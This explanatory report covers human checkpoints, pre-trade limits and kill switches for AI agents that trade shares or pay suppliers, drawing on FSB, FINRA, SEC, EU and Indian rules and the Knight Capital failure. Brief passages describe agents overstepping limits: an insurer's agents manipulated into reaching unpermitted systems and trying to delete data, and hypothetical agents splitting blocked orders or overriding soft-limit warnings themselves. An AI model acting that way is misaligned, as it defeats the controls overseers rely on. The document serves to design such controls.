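# Human Approval Requirements for AI Agents That Trade and Make Payments

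## What human checkpoints are and who can require them

A human checkpoint is a point where a person must approve what an automated system does, or can change or stop it. Financial firms have long had them. In many companies, one employee prepares a large bank transfer and a second must release it. On a trading desk, someone can cancel every order a program has sent. Firms now have to decide where to put checkpoints for AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools, such as order or payment systems.

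In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, warned that agents "pose a distinct challenge for human oversight". An agent could stray from what the firm intended, and staff might not know or be able to intervene quickly, according to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). Firms are going ahead anyway. JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, has spoken of deploying agents in 2026 that run by themselves for hours, but he thought longer-running agents were not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns, The Asian Banker reported. In the United States, Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee have pressed the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission for the agency's view of retail brokerage platforms that offer trading by agents, Law360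 reported in *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.

### How an agent differs from a trading algorithm

Trading without a person approving each order is not new. In algorithmic trading, a computer program sets the terms of orders, such as timing, price or size, with little or no human involvement. The advocacy group Better Markets, in its response to the FSB, put this at an estimated 60–70% of trades.

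A conventional trading algorithm follows fixed rules, so it sends the same orders whenever it gets the same market data. One common type sells a large block of shares over a day, in pieces sized to the volume the market usually trades each hour. People apply their judgement before the first order, when a developer writes the schedule, a tester runs it on past data and a manager approves it.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokerage firms. In January 2026, its chief regulatory operations officer, Greg Ruppert, defined trade execution agents in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* as autonomous systems that "analyze market conditions, generate trading strategies, and execute transactions", with varying levels of human oversight. Conventional algorithms also read the market and send orders, but a person devises their strategies. If an agent generates a strategy during the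 trading day, a manager who signed off the agent last month approved its limits and test results without seeing that strategy. Ruppert also warned that agents lack tacit knowledge and may lack the predictability that ordinary supervision assumes.

This describes a practice that is still taking shape. FINRA's *Types of AI Agents* lists trade execution agents among six types that firms are "beginning to explore", alongside agents for customer conversation, fraud detection and other work, and Ruppert gives no count of firms that let agents trade. The boundary is also less sharp than his phrase "without predefined rules or logic programming" suggests. Some trading firms already use machine-learning models whose responses nobody wrote out by hand. An agent's orders can also still pass through systems with fixed rules, such as price and size limits, so the phrase describes the agent's planning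 better than it describes the systems between the agent and the market.

The glossary definition in the FSB's June 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, covers systems that perform complex and extended tasks autonomously, "often" with limited human oversight. Under either definition, software that must wait for a person before it trades can still be an agent, and the firm chooses how much freedom it has.

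### From goal to settlement

Suppose a $200 million fund holds 300,000 shares of one company at $40 each, or 6% of its assets. The portfolio manager wants to cut the holding to 4% by Friday, which means selling 100,000 shares, and she gives the job to an agent.

She can first control the sale before the agent acts, by setting its mandate, the recorded limits on what it may do. It might allow the agent to sell up to 100,000 shares of this one company, at no less than $39, on two named exchanges, until Friday's close. If the order system enforces those limits, she has ruled out many bad outcomes without reviewing any orders.

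The agent then reads prices and volumes and proposes a plan, such as twenty orders of 5,000 shares each. At this point a person can give pre-execution approval, which means the agent doesn't carry out the proposed action until she accepts it. She might approve the whole plan once or each order separately. Approving each order gives her twenty chances to catch a mistake, but it also delays every order, and a price that was sensible when the agent proposed it may be out of date by the time she approves it.

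Next the order goes through pre-trade controls, which automatically check things like price, size and credit, and reaches the exchange. A trader can watch the orders live and change or withdraw them. The trader can also use a kill switch, which immediately cancels open orders or halts a system. If the trader uses the kill switch after the fund has sold 60,000 shares, the other 40,000 stay in the fund. The completed sales stand, except in the rare cases where an exchange cancels plainly erroneous trades. In the United States, trades normally settle, meaning shares and cash change hands, on the next business day.

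After the sale, a person can review the decision record, which stores what the agent proposed, which checks ran, who or what approved the proposal, and what happened. This review comes too late to affect the sale, but it can inform next week's mandate.

A payment offers the same places to stand, with much less time at some of them. Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The treasurer's mandate permits payments to existing suppliers of up to €20,000 each until the end of the month. An invoice arrives for €18,000. The agent matches it to a purchase order and prepares the payment, but the invoice carries a new bank account number, which may be an honest change or a common kind of fraud. The wording of the mandate now matters a great deal. If it identifies suppliers by name, the payment is within limits and goes out. If it identifies them by account number, the payment falls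 outside and can go to a person for approval. (The FSB also mentions approval by value, with one or two people authorising transactions above a set amount.)

Once the company's bank releases an instant payment, the money reaches the other account within seconds, which leaves a person monitoring it little time to intervene. A halt can still stop queued payments and any the agent would have made next. Review may uncover the fraud, but recovery then depends on the receiving bank and on whether the money is still there. A fund that sold the wrong shares can usually buy them back at the market price and know its loss within minutes. The manufacturer has no such remedy, so the mandate and the approval matter more in payments than in trading.

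All these places are inside one firm. Better Markets objects that some dangers appear only when many firms' systems act together, and cites an October 2025 crypto market crash in which simultaneous algorithmic selling set off about $19.3 billion of forced liquidations. The group wants the FSB to state that practices at single firms are necessary but not sufficient. The objection is sound as far as it goes, because the portfolio manager could carefully approve all twenty of her orders and still not know about a thousand similar orders at other firms.

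### The FSB's six forms of oversight

Regulators and firms have their own terms for human checkpoints. The FSB listed six common forms in its consultation report and did not present the list as exhaustive.

- Human in the loop: a person approves every decision the AI makes. The FSB thinks this may suit cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim.
- AI in the loop: an AI system helps with the monitoring, for example by raising alerts to which people respond. The FSB expects that firms may need this as their uses of AI multiply.
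- Human on the loop: the system acts by itself, and a person intervenes periodically or only where necessary, for instance when an output has a low confidence score.
- Human in command: people decide how much autonomy the system has, set its guardrails and manage its overall impact. The FSB aims this form at highly autonomous systems such as agents.
- Kill switch: a person can halt or constrain the system. This ranges from complete shutdown to a gradual return to human operation.
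- Contestability: people can appeal against an output and obtain redress, as when a customer challenges a loan refusal.

A firm can use several of the six at once, and they do not form a scale from strict to lax. In the share sale, the portfolio manager is in command when she writes the mandate, in the loop if she approves each order, and on the loop if she only watches. Contestability hardly arises in that sale, but it matters a good deal when a bank's customer insists that an agent paid someone without permission.

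Authorities use "human in the loop" for different things. The FSB uses it to mean approval of all decisions. The chapter on generative AI in FINRA's 2026 oversight report (FINRA's *GenAI*) raises the question of "where" to have a human in the loop for agents, which implies selected points. The same chapter also applies the phrase to the review of model outputs, including regular checks for errors or bias, which a firm could do the day after. A firm could therefore claim a human in the loop under any of these three arrangements, but only the first two hold anything back before it happens. The test for such a claim is the narrow sense, pre-execution approval, in which the order or payment waits for a person.

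Even when an agent does wait for human approval, the wait may achieve little. The FSB calls oversight meaningful when the humans involved have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". A clerk who formally approves payments but has four seconds for each one lacks the ability, and one who gets into trouble for delays but never for errors lacks the incentive.

The FSB published the final version of the consultation report on 15 October 2026, adding material on agents and keeping human oversight as the tenth of its twelve practices, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). In one case study, a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to reach systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

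### How far each kind of document binds a firm

A person who sets up checkpoints will meet texts of very different legal force, often in similar language. In descending order:

| Kind of document | Who issues it | What happens if a firm ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | The firm breaks the law and faces penalties or claims |
| Regulator's rule | An authority, under powers that a statute gives or recognises | The authority can fine the firm, restrict it or bar it from business |
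| Supervisory guidance | An authority explaining how it expects firms to meet their duties | Usually no breach in itself, but the firm may have to show how else it meets the duty |
| Published observations | An authority reporting what it has seen at firms | No direct consequence |
| International sound practices | A body of authorities from many countries | Nothing, unless a national authority adopts them |
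| Industry white paper | A trade association, firm or consultancy | Nothing, unless a contract makes it binding |

Exchange rulebooks and payment scheme rules contractually bind the firms that join, and they can be as strict as any regulator's rule.

FINRA's texts place binding rules and suggestions close together. Its Rule 3110 requires a brokerage firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business, whether a person or an agent places the order. A few paragraphs later in the same chapter, FINRA tells firms using agents only that they "may wish to consider" where to put human oversight. Ruppert's January text is weaker still, since his disclaimer rules out both new requirements and new interpretations of existing ones. InvestmentNews, in *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*, described the exercise as a two-way conversation, with no formal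 rule changes so far. FINRA discusses agents again in its report for 2027, as Almazora (2026) reported in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has also published both observations and something closer to guidance. FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and testing programmes. FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, sets out expectations based on older duties. The regulator reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers when they use agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

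The FSB cannot bind anyone, because its charter gives its activities no legal force. The FSB adds that a firm that adopts the practices must still meet local law. But the law firm Linklaters expects that supervisors may come to use the practices to judge whether firms meet existing obligations, and Skadden, in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), advises firms to consider measuring their governance against them now. The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body, broadly agreed with the report's account of benefits and risks but asked the FSB in July to keep the practices and case studies from becoming prescriptive (GFMA, 2026). The law firms are probably right, because a standard such as "reasonably designed" does not specify what firms must do, and an examiner who wants to know what reasonable firms do with agents will find few other sources.

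The texts on agents and automated trading come mainly from these bodies:

- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the US federal agency for securities markets, brokers and investment advisers.
- FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its member brokerage firms, under the SEC's supervision.
- The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) is the US federal agency for futures and most swaps.
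- The FCA regulates the conduct of financial firms and markets in the United Kingdom, including payment firms.
- The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of British banks, insurers and the largest investment firms.
- The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) drafts technical standards for EU markets, which become law when the European Commission adopts them.
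- The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is that country's central bank and its financial regulator.
- The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) supervises Hong Kong's banks.
- The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) brings together securities regulators and, like the FSB, has no power over firms.

Whichever of them issued a text, a firm has to determine both whether it is binding and what kind of human control it requires. It may require a person to approve an action before it happens, or only that a person be able to limit or stop it. For the share sale, the first kind of requirement would mean that the agent could not send its orders to the exchange until the portfolio manager approved them. A mandate and a kill switch would satisfy the second.

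## Automatic limits that every order must pass

Regulators wrote most of the binding rules for an agent's orders before firms used AI agents. The rules cover automated trading in general and place duties on the firm that sends an order to the market, whatever software or person composed it. An AI agent selling shares must therefore pass the same checks as a conventional algorithm. None of these checks apply to a payment to a supplier. The checks run automatically, and people are involved mainly before trading starts and when a check blocks an order.

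### The broker's duties in the United States

Only registered brokers can be members of a US stock exchange, so a fund's order reaches the exchange through a broker. Until 2011, some brokers lent customers their exchange identifier and let orders go straight to the market unchecked. Under this practice, called "naked access", a broker might not know what its customers were trading in its name. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which adopted Rule 15c3-5, illustrates the danger with a malfunctioning algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, the algorithm will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

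Rule 15c3-5 ended naked access. Since July 2011, a broker must have controls that are reasonably designed to reject:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit
- orders with a price or size outside set bounds, either singly or over a short period
- orders that look like duplicates
- orders that break a rule applying before entry, such as a trading halt, or that involve securities the customer may not trade.

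The credit check counts orders entered, whether or not they have traded. Suppose a customer has a limit of $1 million and its agent has $900,000 of buy orders waiting. The broker's system must reject another buy order for $200,000, although the customer has not yet bought anything. Some strategies send many orders but few of them trade, so the SEC allows brokers to count waiting orders at less than their full value if they base the discount on a reasonable model and keep checking its accuracy.

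The SEC concluded that, in fast electronic markets, brokers had to automate the financial checks and apply them before sending an order to the exchange. Manual review of every order can't replace these checks. The broker's staff set the limits after reviewing each customer's business, finances and trading patterns, and they document the decision.

The broker must also keep "direct and exclusive control" of the checks. It may buy the software from another company if that company is independent of the customer. It may also use a written contract to assign some regulatory checks to another registered broker that knows the end customer better, but it remains responsible for the whole system. The SEC refused to let customers run the controls because a customer would be policing itself. The same reasoning counts against letting an agent change its own limits, even when the broker runs the agent,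 since the SEC expected only appropriate broker staff to make changes.

Each year the broker must review the controls, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule and that the review took place. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* page describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for this certification. The SEC estimated that certification would take five hours of the chief executive's time a year, at $4,055 an hour. That is enough time to question the people who ran the tests, but the certification covers the system as a whole, and the chief executive sees hardly any individual orders.

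FINRA's Regulatory Notice 15-09, from March 2015, suggests supervisory practices for algorithmic trading in five areas: general risk assessment, code development, testing, trading systems and compliance. That notice is guidance, but the registration rule FINRA announced a year later in Notice 16-21 is binding. Since January 2017, anyone at a member firm who is primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy, or who supervises that work from day to day, has had to pass an examination and register as a securities trader.

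An agent can't register with FINRA, so a firm whose agent devises trading strategies still has to name a person. The obvious candidate is whoever sets the agent's objectives and gives it tools. But FINRA wrote its registration rule for human designers, and it is unclear how well the named person has to understand a strategy the agent has just devised.

For futures, the CFTC proposed Regulation AT in 2015, which would have required certain automated traders to register and to run their own pre-trade controls, testing and monitoring. Trading firms objected most strongly to a provision that would have given the agency access to their source code without a subpoena. The CFTC narrowed the proposal in 2016 and withdrew it in 2020. Later that year it adopted three principles for exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruption from electronic trading, must subject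 all electronic orders to its own pre-trade controls, and must promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. Clearing brokers must also screen electronic orders against limits for each account. An agent's futures orders therefore still have to pass automatic limits, but the CFTC has no rule like the 2015 proposal requiring the trading firm to test the agent first.

### Testing and sign-off in the European Union and the United Kingdom

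European law starts before the algorithm is in use. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment firms, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have effective systems and risk controls. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, sets out the details. Britain kept RTS 6 after it left the EU.

RTS 6 requires a firm to test an algorithm away from its live systems and make sure it does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. A person designated by senior management must then authorise its deployment and every substantial update. Before deployment, the firm sets limits on the number of instruments the algorithm trades and venues it uses, on the price, value and number of its orders, and on its positions.

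Once the algorithm is live, Article 15 requires these pre-trade controls:

- price collars, which block or cancel orders outside set price bounds
- maximum values and maximum volumes for orders
- a maximum number of messages, so that the algorithm can't flood a venue with new, changed and cancelled orders
- a throttle that disables the system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

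The firm must also assess itself every year. Its risk management function writes a validation report on the algorithms, strategies and approval process, internal audit checks the report, and senior management approves it. The firm also tests, as part of the assessment, whether its systems can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Algorithmic trading* (2018), known as SS5/18, gives British banks and large investment firms further guidance and also covers markets that RTS 6 leaves out, such as spot foreign exchange. The PRA expects firms to have code tested by a team that did not write it, and to keep an inventory of all risk controls that shows each one's current setting, who may change it, and how far they may change it without authorisation.

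The table shows where each text requires or expects a person to act.

| Task | Rule 15c3-5 (US) | RTS 6 (EU and UK) | SS5/18 (UK guidance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the limits | The broker's own staff, for each customer | The firm, before deployment | A named owner for each control |
| Approve deployment | No specific sign-off | A person designated by senior management | Every relevant function, including risk management |
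| Release a blocked order | No specific procedure | Risk management verifies and a designated individual authorises | Escalation under the firm's trading policy |
| Check the system each year | The firm reviews and the chief executive certifies | Risk management reports, audit checks, senior management approves | Independent staff review the inventories |
| Answer for the result | The broker whose identifier is on the order | The firm, even if it bought the software | A senior manager with stated responsibility |

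Firms do not always do this well, even with conventional algorithms. In August 2025, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* reported on how a sample of firms trading with their own money complied with RTS 6. Reed Smith's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* says the weaknesses included incomplete documents, inconsistent testing records, uneven technical knowledge among compliance staff and unclear ownership of trade controls. Unclear ownership matters most here, because if nobody is responsible for a limit, nobody will think to lower it when the firm connects an agent.

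EU supervisors found something similar when they examined pre-trade controls in 2024, after a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. ESMA (2026) reported in a February supervisory briefing that most firms had the controls, but that their practices often diverged and were not always robust. The briefing does not bind firms, but ESMA encourages national supervisors to use it in inspections. In Britain, the FCA has proposed moving RTS 7, the companion standard for trading venues, into its own handbook (A&O Shearman, *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*).

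### Approval of each order is the exception

Rule 15c3-5 requires an automatic check of each order, and RTS 6 requires a person to approve the algorithm. None of these rules requires a person to approve every order. A firm can add that approval before execution, but it can't replace what the rules require.

ESMA treats trading as algorithmic under MiFID II if a computer has determined the price, timing, quantity or any other individual parameter of the order, even if a trader authorises the order before it goes out. Some European firms may argue that this authorisation takes their trading outside the definition, which covers trading with "limited or no human intervention", but ESMA rejects that argument. Software that only tells a trader about an opportunity is outside the definition, provided the execution isn't algorithmic either.

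RTS 6 does not apply to an agent that writes "this share looks expensive" and leaves a trader to decide how many to sell, at what price and when. If the agent fills in the order form and the trader only approves it, the firm needs the testing, limits and yearly assessment that RTS 6 requires. ESMA's reading is sensible because a trader who approves a form in a few seconds has rarely recalculated the price.

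RTS 6 requires a person's decision on an individual order in one situation, when the firm wants to send an order that its own controls have blocked. The risk management function must verify the request, and a designated individual must authorise it. The exception must be temporary, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. Requiring human review for this small number of orders is more realistic than having people read every order, though it depends on the limits catching the right ones.

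### India approves each algorithm

For retail investors, India instead requires brokers to get the stock exchange's permission for each algorithm they offer, under a framework that the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) issued in February 2025. Every algorithmic order carries an identifier from the exchange, which lets investigators trace it to an approved algorithm. The framework took full effect in April 2026 after several delays.

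SEBI classifies algorithms by whether the user can see how they work. A "white box" is an execution algorithm whose logic is disclosed, so a user could reproduce it. If the logic is hidden, the algorithm is a "black box". Its provider must register as a research analyst and keep a research report on the algorithm. When the provider changes the logic, it must register the algorithm again and write a new report. The broker stays responsible to the customer throughout.

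In India, exchange staff review the trading algorithm, which the United States and Europe mostly leave to the firm. The staff approve the algorithm and not its orders, so India has no order-by-order approval either. Investors who write their own programs have to register them only if the programs send orders faster than a threshold, which the exchanges initially set at ten a second. An agent built on a language model may take several seconds to process a single trade, so one that an investor runs at home would normally stay well below the threshold and not have to be registered.

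### One sale against hard and soft limits

Firms commonly set two levels for each check. An order that exceeds the lower level, called the soft limit, triggers a warning that a trader can override. An order that exceeds the higher level, called the hard limit, is blocked, and the trader can't release it. ESMA's briefing treats hard limits as mandatory under RTS 6 and soft limits as strongly recommended. Rule 15c3-5 does not use these terms, but the SEC suggested that brokers might want "early warning" mechanisms for customers approaching their credit limit.

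In the earlier example, the fund's agent has until Friday to sell 100,000 shares at about $40, in orders of 5,000, and at no less than $39. The trading desk might apply the following limits. The figures are invented because the rules let firms set their own.

| Check | Soft limit | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price | $39.20 (2% below the market) | $38.00 (5% below the market) |
| Value of one order | $250,000 | $500,000 |
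| Size of one order | 6,000 shares | 12,000 shares |
| Total for the whole sale | 90,000 shares | 100,000 shares |

The agent places an ordinary order to sell 5,000 shares at $39.90 each, worth $199,500 in total. The order passes every check and reaches the exchange without anyone looking at it.

Trading picks up, and the agent offers to sell 8,000 shares at $39.50. The $316,000 order exceeds the soft limits for value and size but not the hard ones. The system holds it and warns the trader, who must retype the quantity to release it. She checks the market, sees why the order is larger, and releases it.

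If the agent adds an extra zero and offers 50,000 shares at $39.90, the system blocks the $1,995,000 order. If the fund really wants to sell that many shares, the desk has to go to risk management and the designated individual.

An agent might misplace a decimal point and offer 5,000 shares at $3.99. The order is worth only $19,950 at that price, so it passes the checks on value and size, but the automatic price limit catches the error. Without that limit, the order could sell to all the waiting buyers, because a sell order at $3.99 accepts any price down to that level.

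Suppose the fund has already sold 60,000 shares when the system blocks the agent's order for 50,000 more. Still trying to reach its goal, the agent splits the order into ten orders of 5,000, each small enough to pass by itself. The check on the total lets through the first six, sends the seventh and eighth to the trader, and blocks the last two. Without that check, the fund would have sold 110,000 shares. In its briefing, ESMA says it expects firms to apply value and volume limits to the whole sale as well as to its parts, and it warns against traders splitting blocked orders to get around a limit. An agent that tries another way whenever a tool returns an error could do the same without anyone intending it.

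An offer at $38.50 is below the portfolio manager's minimum of $39, but the hard limit only stops prices below $38. The system would warn the trader, who might release the order without knowing about the mandate. The desk chose its limits to catch errors, and they don't reflect what the portfolio manager wanted. Someone has to enter her $39 minimum as a hard limit for this sale.

A soft limit amounts to human approval before execution for the orders that trigger it, but only if the warning goes to a human. If an agent has taken over the trader's screen, the warning may go to the agent, which can type the quantity again as easily as the trader could. ESMA's briefing recommends that overriding a soft limit require active input from the trader. A firm using agents should make sure that the agent's login can't provide that input.

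### When the strategy changes and the code does not

The European system of sign-off relies on a firm knowing when its algorithm has changed, but an agent's behavior can change without anyone editing the code. The agent may drop yesterday's plan after reading a news story. An employee may reword its instructions, or a supplier may replace the underlying model with a newer one.

ESMA defines a material change as one that could affect how an algorithm, system or strategy behaves, how much risk it carries or whether it complies with the rules. Its examples of changes after which firms should consider testing again include retraining a machine-learning component and replacing an outside provider. ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Under this definition, a new model from the supplier or a substantial rewording of the agent's instructions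 should lead to a review, even if the firm's own code stays the same.

It is hard to decide whether an agent has been modified when it changes its own plan. ESMA describes a trading strategy as a set of decision logic that pursues a defined objective, and wants each strategy to be testable and distinguishable from others. Under that description, selling evenly over a week and selling on bad news are different strategies, and a test of one provides little evidence about the other. Switching between them could therefore count as a modification, although one view is that nothing has been modified because the firm approved an agent that makes plans.

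The second view fits the purpose of the rules better, but taken literally it could require new tests and a new signature every day. The PRA's guidance is similar. It expects firms to treat any variation of an algorithm as a new one and not to split a significant change into small pieces that get lighter tests. SEBI's requirement to re-register changed logic would be just as hard to meet for an agent that rewrites its logic daily. A workable compromise is to test a fixed set of strategies, let the agent choose among them, and send anything else to a person. The firm loses some of the benefit it wanted from an agent, but it can say which strategies it approved.

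The automatic limits still apply, but they only check orders against numbers, so they can't catch a bad plan. Suppose the fund has 40,000 shares left to sell on Thursday. The agent waits until the last ten minutes of trading and sends eight orders of 5,000 shares at about $39.60. Each order is worth about $198,000, and the only warnings are about the running total, which the trader expects near the end of a sale. If others sell 60,000 shares in those minutes, the fund makes up 40% of the selling just as the market sets its closing price. Selling this way is expensive, and it can resemble marking the close, a form of market manipulation in which someone trades late in the day to move the closing price.

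Staff watching the market live may notice manipulation, but the formal checks for it can come after the fund has sold the shares. RTS 6 requires the surveillance system to be able to produce its alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of the next trading day if manual work is involved. The SEC likewise said that brokers need not run their surveillance for manipulation immediately.

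An agent can also weaken a limit by changing its strategy, even if the limit itself stays the same. Suppose a broker's model assumes that 5% of a customer's waiting orders will trade, so $10 million of orders counts as $500,000 against the customer's credit limit. If the agent moves to prices at which half of the orders trade, the real exposure is $5 million, ten times the amount counted. The broker must keep checking its model, but the credit limit won't work properly until it does.

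Still, limits have an advantage over sign-off, because some of them hold regardless of the agent's reasoning. If the order system lets the agent trade only one company's stock, up to 100,000 shares and at no less than $39 each, the agent can't buy another company's stock, whatever strategy it adopts. Selling all the shares at $39 instead of $40 would cost the fund $100,000, or 0.05% of its $200 million. A portfolio manager can reasonably accept that loss without reading each plan.

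She could not accept it so easily if she had told the agent to trade any large company's shares at its own discretion. Under the same limit of $500,000 per order, twenty orders a day could build up $10 million of positions she never chose. For an agent with such a broad task, the firm should first cap the number of instruments and the total position, as RTS 6 already requires of investment firms, and then decide which of the remaining orders are worth having a person review.

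## Stopping an agent that is going wrong

Approval and automatic limits cannot stop an agent's order that has already traded or a payment that has already left the bank. A person can still prevent the next one if they notice the problem in time and have a working kill switch. European law requires firms that trade by algorithm to have live monitoring and a kill switch. Those rules do not cover the manufacturer's agent that pays suppliers, so the manufacturer's treasurer has to design both herself.

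### Live monitoring and the five-second alert

Article 16 of RTS 6, the European Commission's standard for algorithmic trading, requires a firm to monitor its algorithms in real time for signs of disorderly trading whenever it is sending orders. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a control function that does not report to that trader, such as risk management, must do this. An outside company may do the independent monitoring if it can challenge the trader. A London firm whose agent trades in Tokyo overnight therefore needs people monitoring it overnight.

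The monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it. Staff must then respond "in a timely manner", which RTS 6 does not define in seconds. In practice, staff account for most of the delay. In the earlier example, the agent sells the fund's last 40,000 shares just before Thursday's close, in orders of 5,000 every 75 seconds. The desk has set an alert for when the fund's sales exceed 25% of all selling in the share. After 75 seconds the fund has sold 5,000 shares and everyone else 7,500, so the fund's share of selling is 40%, and the alert appears within five seconds. The trader takes two minutes to review the orders and halt the agent. By then it has sold 15,000 shares, and the fund keeps the other 25,000. Raising the alert within one second would not have changed this, but the third order would have been prevented if the trader had taken one minute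 instead of two.

The alert worked because somebody had anticipated that condition. With an agent, useful warnings can also come before any order. The FSB's consultation report describes firms that monitor which tools and data an agent uses, since an agent that queries databases it does not need may be straying from its task. If the agent selling shares starts opening client records, someone should stop it, even if every order so far has been fine.

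Regulators, trading venues and, where relevant, clearing members must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times. The firm must also test its contact procedures, including those used at night, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. RTS 6 requires a written policy on using the kill switch and a limit on how many people have critical access to the firm's systems, but it does not specify who may use the switch. A sensible policy names at least two people on every shift, either of whom can halt an agent without anyone else's approval. Requiring a second person's approval makes more sense for restarting an agent than for stopping it.

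### What the switch has to reach

Article 12 requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, at any or all of the venues it is connected to. This includes orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, so that it can withdraw one algorithm's orders and leave the rest. If three agents share one login, the desk may have to cancel the orders of all three. The FSB lists individual identifiers for agents among the steps firms take.

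Cancelling an order does not prevent new ones, and an agent instructed to sell 40,000 shares by Friday may simply send another. Article 14 separately requires arrangements to shut down the algorithm or the trading system without creating disorderly trading conditions. The button on the trader's screen should therefore both cancel the agent's orders and shut the agent down. It should also work at the order system, outside the agent, because typing "stop" into the agent's instructions only helps if the agent follows it.

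European trading venues must be able to cancel a member's orders if, for example, the member cannot delete them itself and asks for help, or the venue has suspended the member. Venues also operate circuit breakers, which pause trading after a large price move. In the United States, for most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index halts all share trading for 15 minutes, and so does a 13% fall. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Individual shares have their own pauses. Circuit breakers react to prices, so they do not stop an agent that sells the wrong shares at ordinary prices.

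### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it failed to stop its own order router, a conventional program with no AI agent. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the day in detail. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

In late July, Knight had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. That server still held Power Peg, an old function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once turned Power Peg on. Knight had also moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and had never retested the function. Whenever an order with that setting reached the eighth server, the server kept sending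 orders to the market for shares the customer had already received.

The first warnings were 97 emails that an internal system sent to a group of staff from 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened. The emails identified the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff did not generally read them, and nobody acted on them.

After the opening at 9:30, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. But the monitoring tool did not show the limit, raised no automatic alerts, fell behind when volumes were high and could not block orders. Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology staff searched for the fault while the router kept trading. At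 one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and the old function started up on those as well.

When the orders stopped after about 45 minutes, Knight held unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. It lost more than $460 million and came close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The SEC (2013) announced that the $12 million fine was the first penalty under the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. That rule has no equivalent of Article 12, but the SEC treated Knight's lack of guidance on incidents as a breach of the broker's general duty to control its risks.

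A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes comes to about $10.2 million a minute, so Knight lost the amount of its fine roughly every 70 seconds. If the loss had built up at a constant rate, an earlier halt would have had these results:

| Halt after | Loss by then | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10.2 million | $449.8 million |
| 5 minutes | $51.1 million | $408.9 million |
| 20 minutes | $204.4 million | $255.6 million |

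The losses surely built up at an uneven rate. Removing the good code made the problem worse partway through, so the first minutes may have cost less than the average, and an early halt may have saved more than the average rate suggests. Even after a halt, Knight would have had to get rid of the shares, and the final loss also depended on the prices it got.

Assuming the same constant rate, the positions grew by about $2.5 million a second. If Knight had connected the account's $2 million limit to an automatic stop, the router would have halted within about a second. Even an alert that met the European standard would have arrived after about 7,000 trades. A person is too slow to make the first halt in a case like this, so software should stop the system at a preset threshold and leave people to decide what happens next.

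### A halt procedure for an agent

Stopping Knight's router would have meant disconnecting eight servers. An agent may hold logins to several systems, may have passed work to other agents and may be halfway through a task that no single system records. RTS 6 does not mention sub-agents, and the FSB's report lists controls without arranging them into a procedure. A firm could use this order:

1. Revoke the agent's access. Block its identifier at the order system or the bank connection, then end its active sessions and withdraw its credentials and tool permissions.
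2. Stop its sub-agents, meaning any agents to which it has delegated work, and revoke their access too.
3. Cancel open orders and hold queued payments, using a login that does not belong to the agent.
4. List the unfinished work, including partly filled orders, incomplete hedges and payments without a confirmation.
5. Hand the list to a named person, together with the mandate and any deadlines.
6. Restart the agent only when a designated person has authorised it.

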